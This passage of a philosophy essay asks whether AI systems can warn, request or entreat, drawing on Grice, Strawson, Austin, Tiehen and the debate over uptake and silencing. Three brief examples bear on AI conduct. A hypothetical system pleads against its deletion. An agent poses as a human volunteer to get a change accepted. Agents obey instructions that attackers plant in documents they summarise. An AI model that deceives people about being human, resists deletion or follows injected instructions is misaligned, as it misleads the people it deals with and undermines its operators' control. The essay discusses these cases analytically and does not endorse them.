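Premise 3 may still be partly right. The private has an intention because the order changed his state of mind. If all the goals belong to the developers and nothing inside the machine corresponds to them, then the machine is like the watch. The issue is then whether anything inside the machine corresponds to the goals, rather than where they came from.

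### Objectives in place of intentions

Green and Michel avoid the dispute over machine intentions by requiring only that a speaker have objectives. They follow David Armstrong, who proposed in 1971 replacing intentions with objectives in Grice's analysis of communication. Intending to do something, unlike having it as an objective, seems to require some confidence that one can do it. A castaway who throws a bottle with a message into the sea may have the objective of reaching a rescuer, even if he is so doubtful of success that it would be odd to say he intends to. Armstrong held that the analysis loses nothing by the change.

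Another reason Green and Michel speak of "objectives" rather than "intentions" is that the word "objective" does not suggest consciousness. Some intentions seem to involve consciousness, especially those that a person has formed but not yet acted on, which may consist largely of mental images, inner speech and impulses.

Objectives are more than goals. A robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of cleaning a floor, in that it adjusts its behaviour until the floor is clean, and in a sense a plant that turns towards the light has a goal too. Neither needs to represent anything. Green and Michel ascribe an objective only if the system has a representation with content such as "Put the marble in the bowl" and treats it as a description of how the world is to be changed. The system must also be complex and perceptive enough to justify crediting it with the relevant concepts, so that it can tell marbles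 from dice, and it must be able to draw simple inferences, such as from "The marble is in the bowl" to "The marble is not in the cup". They add that ascribing such states is justified when the best explanation of the system's behaviour requires them.

The coding agent could plausibly satisfy these conditions for its access request. It might represent "get read access to the log folder" among its remaining steps, keep trying until it has access, and then stop. It might distinguish read access from write access, and infer that access to the parent folder would also work. Its behaviour would be hard to explain without mentioning that it was trying to get access to the log folder.

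If this is right, premise 2 of the short argument is too strong and premise 3 no longer matters. But so far the agent's objective is only about a folder. To request access in Strawson's sense, it also needs the objective that the engineer recognise what it is trying to achieve. Replacing the word "intention" with "objective" doesn't remove that requirement.

### The chatbot that cannot pray

This remaining requirement is the target of Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, which appeared in 2026. Tiehen takes no position on whether language models have intentions, and is content to speak of objectives. He argues that whatever states the models have, none of them can be about anybody's mind. The argument goes as follows:

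1. Nothing can learn about causes from purely statistical data unless it starts with some causal assumptions.
2. Language models learn from purely statistical data, and start with no causal assumptions.
3. Theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions and to reason about them, is knowledge of a causal theory.
4. Communicative intentions are about other people's minds, so forming them requires theory of mind.
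5. Speech acts require communicative intentions.

Tiehen concludes from premises 1 and 2 that language models do not understand causation. He then uses the remaining premises to conclude that these models perform no speech acts.

Premise 1 comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with a study by José-Antonio Espín-Sánchez and colleagues, who examined church records from Murcia in Spain for the years 1600 to 1836. If the church had prayed for rain in the previous month, the probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher than if it had not. This could be because prayer causes rain. The explanation that Espín-Sánchez and colleagues favour is that droughts lead people to pray and, in that region, also tend to end in rain. The correlation is the same on both hypotheses, so the records cannot decide between them. Pearl writes P(rain | prayer) for the probability of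 rain given that one observes prayer, and P(rain | do(prayer)) for the probability of rain if somebody intervenes and makes prayer happen. It can be true that

P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

and false that

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain).

If prayers for rain are correlated with rain but don't cause it, hearing them is a reason to take an umbrella, but praying won't get tomorrow's softball game called off. Pearl holds that a learner who has only probabilities based on observation cannot work out the probable effects of an action without causal assumptions. According to Tiehen, ordinary language models are such learners, because they learn only how likely one piece of text is to follow another.

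For premise 3, Tiehen relies on the theory-theory, the leading psychological account of how people understand each other. On this account, people have an unspoken theory with clauses such as "fear causes flight". Tiehen shows why such a theory is useless to anyone who lacks the idea of a cause. Suppose the whole theory is that bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety and anxiety causes nail-biting. Someone who doesn't know the words "pain" and "anxiety" could learn them from this sentence: there are two states, *x* and *y*, such that bodily damage causes *x*, *x* causes *y*, and *y* causes nail-biting. Pain is *x* and anxiety is *y*. But a reader who doesn't already understand "causes" would learn nothing from the sentence.

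Tiehen then imagines a church in Murcia that uses a chatbot to answer prayer requests on social media. The chatbot writes "Please God, make it rain" only when people mention a drought, so nobody could tell its messages from a human employee's. Tiehen denies that the chatbot prays, because as far as it understands what it is doing, it is just sending out text. It does not realise that its words might have anything to do with later rainfall. More importantly, it has no idea that God, or anyone else, might recognise the purpose of its words and respond for that reason.

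If Tiehen is right about the chatbot, the coding agent does not request access to the log folder either. On his view, all the agent knows about the words "Please give me read access" is that they tend to precede read access.

### Learning by doing

Pearl's point concerns learners who only observe. Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers are more optimistic about what language models can learn about causes, but assumes Pearl's view to see what follows from it. Pearl's point is a serious one for a model that has learned only by predicting text, but it applies less neatly to an agent whose training includes acting and seeing what happens.

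If a company's engineers restart a server whenever it begins to fail, the company's records will show restarts followed by outages, much as prayers were followed by rain in Murcia. A model that learned only from those records could not tell whether restarts cause outages. An agent that can restart healthy servers would soon find that nothing bad happens, and so would learn something about P(outage | do(restart)) from its own actions.

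Reinforcement learning on coding tasks gives a model many trials of this kind. Because the model chooses tokens partly at random, it sometimes tries different actions in the same situation, roughly as an experimenter does. Human feedback gives it similar trials with people, although the raters' scores are weak evidence of what any of them believed.

So if "purely statistical data" means data from observation alone, premise 2 is false of some systems that now write warnings and requests. This removes the reason for thinking that those systems could not learn about causes, but it doesn't show that they have. Trial and error can teach a learner which action to take in which situation without teaching it why the action works. Tiehen mentions that Pearl and his co-author Dana Mackenzie place most animals on the lowest level, mere association, even though animals constantly act on the world. He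 considers this uncertain, but if it is correct, acting is not enough for causal understanding.

Another objection is that much of what people write is about causes, including reports of experiments and manuals that explain what happens when someone presses a button. A child can learn from a book that smoking causes cancer without running a trial. Tiehen's discussion of mental words suggests a reply. He argues that success in theory-of-mind tests does not show theory of mind. In "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the words "pain" and "crying" are both visible, but Joanna's pain is hidden, and people need a causal theory to infer it. A language model could learn which words accompany "pain" without inferring anything hidden. He might add that the child already knew what a cause was before reading the book.

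This describes one way a model could do without causal understanding. Finding out whether a given model works that way requires examining its internals, which the argument from learnability was supposed to make unnecessary.

Simulation theory is also a rival to Premise 3. It holds that people understand others by imitating in their own minds what goes on in the other person, rather than by applying a theory. Tiehen sets this view aside. If it were correct, a system without a causal theory of minds might still have some grasp of them, provided its own states were similar enough to ours to simulate them.

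### Infants and animals

Premises 4 and 5 together give the standard reading of Grice, which many philosophers and psychologists think demands too much even of people. To have intention 2, a speaker must *intend* his hearer to *recognise* that he *intends* her to *believe* something, so he must represent four mental states, each about the next. Strawson's fourth intention brings the number to six. One-year-olds point at things for other people's benefit, and it is hard to believe they have such complex thoughts.

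Moore says in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development* that the standard reading requires a concept of belief, the ability to make complex inferences about other people's goal-directed behaviour, and the ability to handle those four levels. On that reading, children would need these abilities before they could communicate, so communication could not help them acquire the abilities. Moore argues that there are "minimally Gricean acts", which have the structure Grice described but require none of the three abilities. He reviews other attempts to deal with the same difficulty in *Ontogenetic Constraints on Grice's Theory of Communication*.

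A small girl catches her father's eye, points at a cup on a high shelf and keeps looking at him until he gets it down. She wants the cup, and she seems to want him to notice that she is addressing him. She doesn't need to have any view about what he believes.

A similar act would be easier for a machine, and requesting would be easier than warning. A request aims at an action, so the coding agent could have the objective of getting the engineer to open the folder without having a concept of belief. It would also need an objective of getting her to attend to the message as one addressed to her, much as the girl catches her father's eye. The database warning aims partly at a belief, but the agent might aim only at keeping the engineer from running the script. Such a directive warning would require no more of the agent than the request does.

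Tiehen could reply that the girl understands that her pointing can get her father to act, and that this is already causal knowledge about a minded being. That seems true, but the knowledge is quite simple ("if I get him to look, he may help"), and an agent could learn this sort of thing by acting. The girl doesn't need a full theory of belief and desire to communicate by pointing.

Others give up Grice's structure altogether for the simpler cases. Dorit Bar-On's *Origins of Meaning* (2013) holds that animals express their states of mind in complex behaviour. They *show* these states to an audience without intentionally telling it anything, and the audience recognises them without having to infer them. In *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought*, Bar-On extends this account to children who cannot yet talk. She offers it as a middle way between Grice, who held that linguistic meaning presupposes complex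 thought, and Davidson, who held that there is no thought without language.

Tiehen concedes that a system without theory of mind might still make assertions if asserting something means expressing a belief, and one can express a belief without having the concept of belief. He acknowledges assuming, without argument, that speech acts require some states about other mental states. Even if expression is enough, however, a system must have a state of mind before it can express it. A dog's growl shows anger only if the dog is angry. Likewise, the plea against deletion would express a desire to continue only if the system had that desire, and the sentence itself is poor evidence of one because it appears in so many stories.

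Włodarczyk (2021), in *Limitations of Non-Gricean Approaches to the Evolution of Human Communicative Abilities*, criticises Bar-On and Green for focusing on what communicative behaviour is for and neglecting the mechanisms that produce it. With animals, one can often make assumptions about the mechanism, since a monkey that screams at a snake is built much like other frightened animals. But a language model's warning might serve the same purpose as a person's and be produced in an entirely different way. Tiehen made this point about the praying chatbot.

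In *Language without communication intention*, Galen Strawson (2018) goes further than Bar-On, arguing that a community could have a flourishing language even if none of its members had any communication intentions. His claim is about the meaning of words, though, not force. He also accepts that we cannot explain linguistic meaning without psychological notions of some kind.

### What it is to intend something

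These arguments mostly assume that there is a fact about whether a system has an intention, and that everyone knows what sort of fact it would be. Grice did not want to fill our conversations with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He thought that speakers rarely plan their sentences, and that we decide what they intended much as we decide what people intend by their other actions. We assume that a speaker intends what people usually intend by those words, and when in doubt we look to the circumstances. At a fire, for example, we can tell that a man calling for a pump does not want a bicycle pump.

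The database warning does well by these standards, because people usually intend such a sentence as a warning and a warning would suit the circumstances. But Grice was describing how we decide which intention to attribute to a creature that we already assume has intentions. That assumption is in doubt for a machine, and whether to make it depends on what an intention is.

On a representational view, an intention is an inner state that represents some outcome and helps to bring it about. Green and Michel's conditions for objectives fit this view. The agent intends the engineer to take notice if it has an inner state that represents her taking notice and it writes its message because of that state. Two systems could then behave alike for a long time even though only one had the intention. The case for Tiehen's chatbot having intentions is weakest on this view, since its behaviour is faultless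 and he objects only to its mechanism.

A dispositional view identifies an intention with a tendency to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. If the engineer asks "Which table?", the agent names it. If she seems to have missed the message, it repeats the warning before she runs the script, and if she says that she is working on a spare copy of the database, it drops the matter. On this view, an agent that would do all this intends her to understand the danger, whatever mechanism produces its behavior. Tiehen remarks that language models might have intentions on accounts like this, which is one reason he does not rest his case on the claim that they lack them.

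Interpretationists start from the person trying to make sense of a system. Daniel Dennett called this person's method the intentional stance. One treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, having beliefs and intentions amounts to little more than being well predicted in this way, provided no simpler method works as well. *Going Dennettian about Gricean communication* uses his view to reconsider the charge that Grice demands too much of our minds. On that view, ascribing four nested mental states may be the best way to make sense of a speaker even if the speaker has no fourfold thought running through his head, and the same would go for a machine.

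The engineer's experience with the agent would probably push her towards the dispositional or the interpretationist view, since she predicts what it will do by asking what it is trying to do, and she is usually right. But she might predict it just as well with a rival description, that the agent writes whatever a careful programmer would write in its place. The two descriptions agree for most purposes. They differ when the agent writes something that fits the pattern of careful programmers' messages but makes no sense as an attempt to tell her something, for instance if it warns her about a table that it has just deleted.

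It is hard to say either that the agent had a communicative intention or that it had none. It seems extravagant to say that the agent intended the engineer to recognise its intention that she recognise its intention, when a change to its instructions might have had it recommend the migration just as fluently. But it also seems wrong to say that nothing in the agent was directed at her, since it read the script, found the one command that mattered, and addressed the person who was about to run it in words she could use. In people, inner representation, stable dispositions and success under interpretation nearly always occur together, so we have not needed to decide which of them "intention" refers to. A language model can have some of them without the others, so each verdict seems right to someone who is thinking of one of them and wrong to someone who is thinking of another.

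The three views differ more in some cases than in others. On all three, the access request has a reasonable chance of being intended, at least in Moore's minimal sense, because it has a definite target and belongs to a task that the agent visibly pursues. The database warning has about the same chance if its point is to stop the engineer, and a smaller one if it must also aim to influence her beliefs. The plea against deletion may be a single sentence unconnected to anything before or after it. If the system does nothing else to avoid deletion when it could, there is no support for an intention on a dispositional view, and an interpreter who assumes that the system wants to survive will predict its behaviour badly. Only a representational view leaves much room for the plea to be intended, because it locates the intention inside the system, where the operator cannot see it.

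## What the audience must recognise

Austin thought that a speaker who has all the intentions Strawson asked for has still not warned anybody if the audience isn't listening. In the ninth lecture of *How to Do Things with Words*, he wrote that he could not be said to have warned an audience unless it heard him and took his words "in a certain sense". He called this effect uptake, by which he meant the audience's understanding of the meaning and force of the speaker's words.

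Austin did not count uptake as a perlocutionary effect. One of his examples is "I tried to warn him but only succeeded in alarming him", which makes sense because an utterance can frighten a hearer who does not take it as a warning. The philosopher Hornsby similarly holds that perlocutionary acts involve incidental consequences outside language, while illocutionary acts belong to language itself. Alarm is presumably one of those consequences, but understanding is not.

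But Austin also said, in his next lecture, that a judge should be able to tell which illocutionary acts a speaker performed just by hearing what he said. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about uptake. A farmer who shouts about his bull may use the same words whether or not the walker is deaf, so the judge would also need to know about the walker. Strawson offers a way to reconcile the two claims. He suggests that knowing the force of an utterance means knowing which illocutionary act, *if any*, the speaker performed in making it. The judge can then tell that the farmer's words had the force of a warning without knowing whether he warned anyone. Similarly, the database warning might have the force of a warning although the agent has not yet warned the engineer.

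### What there is to recognise

An engineer who receives the database warning could go wrong about it in several ways.

| What she has to recognise | How she could miss it |
|---|---|
| The words | The message scrolls past in a long log. |
| The content | She thinks "the customer table" means the one in the test database. |
| The force | She thinks the agent is proposing a comment to put at the top of the script. |
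| The speaker's intention | She thinks a filter adds this sentence to every migration, when in fact the agent meant it for her. |
| The speaker's identity | She thinks a colleague wrote it. |
| The speaker's seriousness | She thinks it is part of a training exercise. |
| The speaker's standing | She doesn't realise that the agent has read the script and is in a position to know. |

Uptake, in Austin's sense, means understanding both the content and the force of an utterance, and a hearer can hardly do that without understanding the words. A hearer can get one of them right and the other wrong. In *Uptake in action*, de Gaynesford (2017) discusses Nancy Bauer's example of a woman who orders a cup of coffee and is brought a measuring cup full of beans. The waiter knew that she was ordering something but misunderstood what she wanted.

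Philosophers disagree about whether recognising the force is the same as recognising the intention. For Strawson, a hearer understands an utterance by taking the speaker to have the complex communicative intention he described, and understands it correctly only if the speaker does have it. In *Who whom?*, de Gaynesford (2023) distinguishes the two and remarks that one may recognise a warning by the speaker's tone of voice. If Strawson is right, the engineer cannot correctly understand the agent's message as a warning unless the agent has that intention. On the other view, she only has to recognise the message's force, whatever gives it that force.

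An audience can recognise a request without knowing who is making it. Suppose an AI agent poses as a human volunteer and asks a software maintainer to accept a change, and he refuses. He is mistaken about who is asking, which might matter a great deal if he were deciding whether to trust the change, but he has still understood the request.

Standing matters most for orders, which misfire if the speaker lacks authority. A stranger can warn or make a request without special standing, although people may pay more attention to a warning from someone in a position to know.

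Uptake also doesn't require the hearer to believe a warning or grant a request. In one of de Gaynesford's examples, a woman says "There is a wasp by your ear" to a man who understands this as a warning but does nothing, because he thinks she is timid. She has still warned him. If the engineer replies to the agent "Thanks, but I have a backup" and runs the migration, her reply shows that she understood the message as a warning. Refusing the access request would show that she understood it as a request, since she couldn't refuse it if she had taken it for something else.

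### Must the audience understand?

Some of the best arguments for Austin's claim come from a debate about free speech. In the 1990s, Hornsby and Rae Langton used the claim to explain how a person can be free to talk and yet unable to do things by talking, which philosophers call illocutionary silencing. In the central example, a woman says "No" to sex and intends to refuse, but the man has come to believe that women say this out of modesty, so he does not take her to be refusing. Caponetto (2020), in *A Comprehensive Definition of Illocutionary Silencing*, quotes Hornsby and Langton as saying that the woman is "not fully successful in refusing". Hornsby and Langton (1998), in *Free speech and illocution*, suggest that the right to free speech protects illocutionary acts as well as the uttering of words.

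If uptake were unnecessary, the woman would have refused and the man would merely have ignored her. That does happen, but it seems to be a different wrong. A man who ignores a refusal knows that the woman has refused and acts against her refusal. In this case, she uses the right words correctly but still cannot get him to see that she is refusing.

Caponetto gives a more general reason to think that uptake matters. Many speech acts change what people owe one another, and it is hard to see how they could do so without the hearer recognising them. Suppose a smoker promises a sleeping friend that he will quit. He may have good reasons to quit, but it is doubtful that he has a commitment *to her*. By the same reasoning, an engineer who has never seen the access request does not yet owe the agent or its user an answer.

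Strawson, however, borrowed objections to requiring uptake from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A man can make a bequest even if nobody reads his will, which suggests that a speaker need only *aim* at uptake. But someone might make a gift in the proper form without expecting anyone to know of it. Strawson concluded that aiming at uptake is a standard but not invariable element of illocutionary acts.

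William Alston went further and denied that any illocutionary act needs uptake. He thought he could tell someone that the dean was coming to dinner, or ask her to bring him a towel, even if she didn't hear him. Alexander Bird and Daniel Jacobson have also rejected the claim about uptake that Langton's argument depends on. Requiring uptake also raises a moral worry. If a refusal needs the man's understanding, his obtuseness prevents the woman from refusing, and she could not truthfully say afterwards that she had refused. A defender of Langton can reply that failing to refuse is not consenting, so the man still acted without consent. That answers the most serious part of the worry, but many people will still want to say that she refused.

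de Gaynesford argues that both sides have generalised from too few examples, and that Austin was more careful than either. Austin wrote that the effect on the audience is "generally" its understanding, and that without the effect the speaker has not "happily, successfully" performed the act. "Unhappy" was his word for acts that have some defect but may still come off, like insincere promises, whereas an unsuccessful act sounds like a misfire. He may not have made up his mind.

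A person can describe himself as a socialist or curse the government without an audience. To entreat or thank someone, he needs that person to understand what he is doing. Other acts need only a witness. A candidate can concede defeat while her opponent's supporters are cheering too loudly for him to hear, provided that someone understands what she is doing. A chairman can adjourn a meeting that has descended into shouting if the secretary writes it down. De Gaynesford thinks that Alston's own examples belong with entreating, because they involve telling *someone* and asking *someone*. If Alston learned that the person he was addressing hadn't heard him, he would naturally say, "Well, I did try to tell you."

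The plea against deletion reads as an entreaty, so on this view the system entreats the operator only if she understands it. If she never sees the plea and a researcher finds it in the logs a month later, the researcher is only a witness, and the system has not entreated the operator, whatever else it may have done.

Warnings are less clear because people talk about them in two ways. A council that puts up a sign about thin ice has issued a warning even if snow covers the sign overnight, but it has not warned the skater who then falls in. "The agent issued a warning" and "the agent warned the engineer" seem to differ in the same way, as do "the agent made a request" and "the agent asked her for access". If so, Austin was right that warning *someone* requires being understood, and Alston was right that a speaker can do something very like warning without being understood.

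Written warnings complicate this, and AI systems mostly communicate in writing. "I warned you on Tuesday, and it isn't my fault that you don't open your email" is an ordinary complaint, and the speaker would feel no need to say "I tried to warn you" instead. Perhaps this is because the recipient was supposed to read his email, so we treat him as if he had. An engineer whose job includes reading the agent's log might be in the same position, but a customer who has never heard of the log would not be.

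The distinction also helps interpret AI research that classifies outputs as speech acts. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) classifies the outputs of language systems as illocutionary acts, and their effects on the world as perlocutionary effects. Some of its examples come from a machine-generated dataset for training other software, and these sentences had almost no audience. If every illocutionary act needed uptake, it would be a mistake to classify them this way. It is more charitable to read the paper as classifying outputs by the force they would have for a suitable reader.

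### When the hearer changes the act

When a hearer misunderstands, one might say that the speaker performed no illocutionary act, or that she performed the intended one less than successfully. In *Silencing as Resistance*, Valek (2023) considers a third option, that she performed a different act entirely.

Imagine a woman who manages a factory floor and has the authority to give orders there. When she tells the workers to clear a gangway, they treat it as a favour to do if they have time. Nobody reproaches them if they don't do it, and she is expected to thank them if they do. After a few weeks, it begins to look as if she has been making requests, although she intended them all as orders.

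According to de Gaynesford, Quill Kukla holds that uptake is recognition that people *enact*, not just a thought in the hearer's head. They enact it by behaving in ways that reflect how the utterance has changed what they may expect of one another. Caponetto applies Kukla's idea to female experts in male-dominated fields, whose hearers may take their assertions as requests for confirmation. *Uptake and Conventionality in Illocution* (Sbisà, 2009) defends a milder version. On de Gaynesford's reading, Sbisà holds that uptake brings about social agreement, which can be tacit, on what the utterance has done.

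These views have some support in ordinary conversation, where speakers often leave the force of their words open. Austin noted that people may agree on what the words meant and still disagree about whether they were an order, a threat, advice or a warning. Suppose a colleague says to the engineer, "You might want to look at that script again." If she answers "Thanks for the warning" and he nods, he has warned her, even if his intention was less definite than that.

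But a hearer's understanding alone should not settle which act a speaker performed. Otherwise, the woman's "No" would become consent because the man took it that way, which is absurd. One could avoid this by requiring the speaker to agree on which act it was. The colleague who nods has accepted the engineer's description, whereas the woman never accepted the man's. The factory manager is harder to classify because she may go along with the workers' description only until the gangway is cleared.

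Intentionalists can also let hearers affect whether a speech act succeeds. Valek reports Lucy McDonald's distinction between "pure" intentionalism, on which the speaker's intention is enough for the act, and "impure" intentionalism, on which the intention determines which act the speaker might perform but other conditions, such as uptake, help determine whether she succeeds. On the impure view, the hearer can make a request fail but cannot turn it into an order. This view seems to fit most warnings and requests better than either extreme, but it doesn't help with speakers who have no definite intention.

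### "Wolf", "Fire!" and a warning inside a game

Hornsby and Langton were mainly concerned with hearers who miss which act the speaker intends. Caponetto thinks that hearers can silence a speaker in other ways as well. They may recognise what she is trying to do but wrongly think that she is insincere, that she is not speaking seriously, or that she lacks the authority it takes. On Caponetto's definition, someone who addresses a speech act to a hearer suffers illocutionary silencing if and only if

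1. the hearer fails to recognise that the speech act meets some condition for its success,
2. it does meet that condition,
3. nothing ordinary interferes, such as headphones or a language the hearer doesn't know, and
4. the failure is systematic.

By "systematic" she means that the failure attaches to the act rather than the wording, so the speaker could not easily avoid it by rephrasing. Someone who says "grumph" when he means to refuse is solely at fault, because he could have used clearer words.

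In de Gaynesford's example, a woman cries "There is a wolf coming!" and people think she is joking or seeking attention. These two possibilities are better kept separate. If people think she is joking, they don't take her to be warning anyone. But the boy in the fable sought attention by giving false warnings. The villagers who finally stayed at home thought he was lying again, so they understood his last cry as a warning but didn't believe it.

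Donald Davidson imagines an actor whose part requires him to shout "Fire! I mean it! Look at the smoke". One night a real fire breaks out in the theatre. He shouts the same words to warn the audience, but they stay in their seats.

Similarly, a man might be playing a fantasy game with a chatbot in the role of an alchemist. He types that he is pouring bleach into ammonia and, to get into the spirit of the game, actually does it in his bathroom. The chatbot writes, "Stop! The fumes could kill you." This is true, but the man takes it for the alchemist's next line.

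| Case | If uptake is necessary | If the speaker need only aim at uptake | If uptake helps settle the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wolf", taken as a joke | She tried to warn them. | She warned them. | Perhaps she made a joke, but she would not accept this. |
| "Wolf", taken as a lie | The boy warned them. | The boy warned them. | The boy warned them. |
| "Fire!" on stage | The actor tried to warn the audience. | He warned them. | Perhaps he only spoke a line of the play, but he would not accept this. |
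| "Stop!" in the game | The chatbot did not warn the man. | It warned him if it aimed to be understood as warning him rather than his character. | It only made a move in the game, unless he later comes to see it differently. |

All three positions agree about the fable, since disbelief doesn't prevent uptake. Caponetto would add that a speaker whose hearers wrongly think her insincere is less than fully successful, because illocutionary acts invite a response and these hearers don't feel invited to respond. Other philosophers have replied that this failure is perlocutionary. They seem to be right, at least about warnings, since the villagers could hardly complain afterwards that nobody had warned them. Caponetto herself grants that a promise still binds a speaker whose hearer thinks he is lying.

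The first two positions disagree about the actor, and both verdicts are plausible. He certainly shouted a warning, but if he had escaped and the audience had not, he might well say that he had tried to warn them. A speaker can ordinarily make the force of an utterance clear by adding "That was a warning", which Strawson observed is part of the warning itself. This doesn't work in the theatre because "I mean it!" is already in the script, and any other sentence the actor adds could be in it too.

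Langton treats the actor's failure and the failed refusal alike, but Caponetto sees a difference. The man in her example knows that the woman is performing a speech act but is wrong about which one, whereas the theatre audience thinks that the actor is only pretending to perform one. People's doubts about AI systems are often like the audience's. Someone who ignores the database warning because "it's only a program" thinks that there is nobody there to warn him, rather than mistaking the warning for a joke or advice.

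Everyone in the theatre would agree that the actor meant his shout as a real warning if they knew about the fire. In the game, finding out about the fumes would not settle whether the chatbot meant its warning as a real one, since an alchemist in a story would also shout "Stop!" when someone mixes poisons. The chatbot can also step out of the fiction more easily than the actor can, by writing "Leaving the game for a moment: don't really do this", which most players would understand. If that would have worked, the failure was not systematic in Caponetto's sense, and the man did not silence the chatbot.

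Whether anyone could silence a chatbot depends on Caponetto's second condition. A hearer who fails to recognise a speaker's intention silences her only if she has that intention. So a reader who denies that an AI system means anything by its warning may be silencing it or may be right, and his state of mind could be the same in both cases.

### Can uptake create a warning?

Suppose the agent had no intention in giving the database warning, but the engineer understood it as a warning anyway. One might hope that her understanding makes up for the missing intention.

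Uptake may seem circular, because if there is no warning until the hearer recognises one, it is unclear what she recognises. Strawson's distinction between force and act removes this difficulty. An utterance can have the force of a warning before anyone has understood it. The hearer recognises this force, and her recognition completes the act of warning her. But the force must already be there, and on Strawson's account it comes from the speaker's intention, except in highly conventional cases.

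de Gaynesford's notion of uptake does not allow it to create force either. He holds that one can recognise only what is there, so there can be no false uptake, any more than there can be false knowledge. If the agent's sentence did not have the force of a warning, the engineer did not give it uptake. She made a mistake, though perhaps a lucky one. On Kukla's and Sbisà's notions, by contrast, uptake is partly a matter of what people do or agree on, and nothing in the notions themselves prevents people from treating an unintended string of words as a warning.

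Hearers may reconsider what they heard when they learn that there was no intention behind it. A parrot says "Look out!" as a slate slides off a roof, and a man jumps aside and tells everyone that the parrot warned him. Then its owner explains that it says this every few minutes. The man will probably still say that the parrot saved him, and he may go on saying "warned" in the sense in which clouds warn of rain. But he will no longer think that the parrot was telling him something. He thought he was recognising a warning, not creating one by his reaction, and he now sees that he mistook the parrot's words for one.

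Strawson's bridge player, by contrast, can redouble without meaning to, because the rules of the game make this possible. The other players' understanding would not be enough by itself. Whether someone could also warn without meaning to depends on what conventions and commitments can do without intentions.

The engineer's case is probably closer to the parrot's. If she discovered that the agent prints "it will delete the customer table" about every script, she would stop treating the message as a warning about this one. She would have no such reason to change her mind if she discovered that the agent writes such sentences only after finding a dangerous command, even if a philosopher told her that it had no communicative intentions. So she takes herself to recognise something more than the words, though it may be less than a full Gricean intention.

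Uptake can therefore complete an act, and it can sometimes settle which of several acts a speaker has performed, but there is little reason to think that it can create an act by itself. Even if a whole village agreed that thunder was a warning from Zeus and changed how it lived, Zeus would not have warned them.

### One machine as another's audience

Companies sometimes run several agents together, so the reader of a machine's warning may be another machine. Suppose the coding agent sends the database warning to a second agent that runs migrations, and the second agent does not run this one.

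A very simple program could halt whenever it finds the words "Do not run" in its input, even in a tutorial that only quotes them. The message would affect the program but get no uptake, much as a thunderclap can send a walker running.

A second agent built on a language model could be more discriminating. It might hold the script back, check which table the script deletes, and run it after finding that the database is a spare copy. It might ignore the same sentence in a tutorial. If the message were "Please run this one later", it might weigh the request against its user's instructions rather than look for a danger. If a person behaved this way, we would explain it by saying that she can tell a warning from a request, and both from a quotation.

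Agents also make mistakes about force. They sometimes obey instructions that an attacker has planted in a document they were only supposed to summarise, treating part of the material as a request to themselves. People can misjudge whom a sentence is for, but a proofreader who reads "Shred all the files" in a manuscript doesn't take it as an instruction. An agent that often makes this mistake cannot have a very secure grasp of the difference between reading a request and receiving one.

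Whether the more discriminating agent gives uptake depends partly on what uptake is. It has a fairly good claim to give uptake on Kukla's notion, because it changes its behaviour in the right way and other agents and people can rely on the change. De Gaynesford's notion is more demanding because he regards recognition as mental, so the doubts about machine intentions also apply to machine understanding. Strawson's is the hardest for a machine to satisfy, because the second agent would have to attribute a communicative intention to the first, and would have to be right about this to understand the message correctly. Anyone who thinks, as Tiehen does, that language models can't form thoughts about other minds will deny both that the first agent can mean the warning and that the second can understand it.

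Warnings between machines raise another difficulty that requests don't. To warn a hearer is to tell it of something against its interest, and it is not obvious that the second agent has any interest in the customer table, since the loss would be the company's. A request requires only that the hearer be able to do what the speaker asks, and the second agent can leave a script alone. So "Do not run this migration" could be a request to the second agent, while "it will delete the customer table" is a warning to the people it works for. If the second agent passes the message on and the engineer reads it, she can understand it herself, so the warning no longer depends on whether the second agent understood anything.

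## Accounts that rest on commitments, norms or conventions

Under some schools of Islamic law, a husband can divorce his wife by saying "talaq" ("divorce") three times. Green and Michel give this as an example of an act whose convention makes the speaker's intention irrelevant. On the strictest version of the rule, the words end the marriage even if the husband only wanted to frighten his wife. After India's Supreme Court set the practice aside in 2017, a husband there would still be married even if he said the words and meant them, because the convention no longer held.

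If some convention gave an AI system the standing to perform a speech act such as triple talaq, nobody would have to look for intentions inside the system. So it matters whether warning and requesting can ever work by convention.

### Official warnings and official requests

Warnings and requests are sometimes conventional. Under many employers' disciplinary rules, a worker who has had a "final written warning" can lose his job for the next offence. The rules give the letter this effect, even if the manager signed it without reading it. In bridge, a bid of four no-trumps in the Blackwood convention is a request for the bidder's partner to show how many aces he holds. The partner should answer even if he suspects that the bidder has forgotten what the bid means.

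A company could make similar rules for its coding agent. Suppose any message the agent tags "blocker" suspends a migration until an engineer clears it, and the security team must answer any "Request access" form the agent files. If the agent uses the tag and files the form, then under the company's rules it has issued a warning and made a request, whether or not it intended to.

This supports the case for AI requests more than the case for AI warnings. Much of what a request does is give somebody something to answer, and its form alone can do that. A warning, however, is supposed to alert somebody to a danger. If the agent tagged scripts at random, each tag would still suspend a migration, but the engineer would say it hadn't warned her of anything.

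The messages in the running cases are in plain English rather than tags or forms, and Strawson seems right that ordinary warnings need no convention beyond those of the language. The plea against deletion has even less support from convention, unless the system's developers have set up a procedure for receiving pleas.

### A function and a penalty

Norms apply to much more speech than official procedures do. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) treat assertion as a social practice governed by norms. They argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. Neither requirement refers to a communicative intention.

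An output has a descriptive function if it is supposed to be true or informative. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that pre-training alone may not give a model's outputs this function, but fine-tuning for correctness or "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to what the model's sources support) can. The requirement that outputs have a descriptive function resembles Green and Michel's condition for verbal signalling, and a talking smoke alarm could meet it.

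The requirement of sanctionability is meant to exclude the alarm. Butlin and Viebahn think that others can sanction a speaker only if

1. they keep track of its credibility,
2. it is sensitive to the fact that they do, and
3. losing credibility is bad for it.

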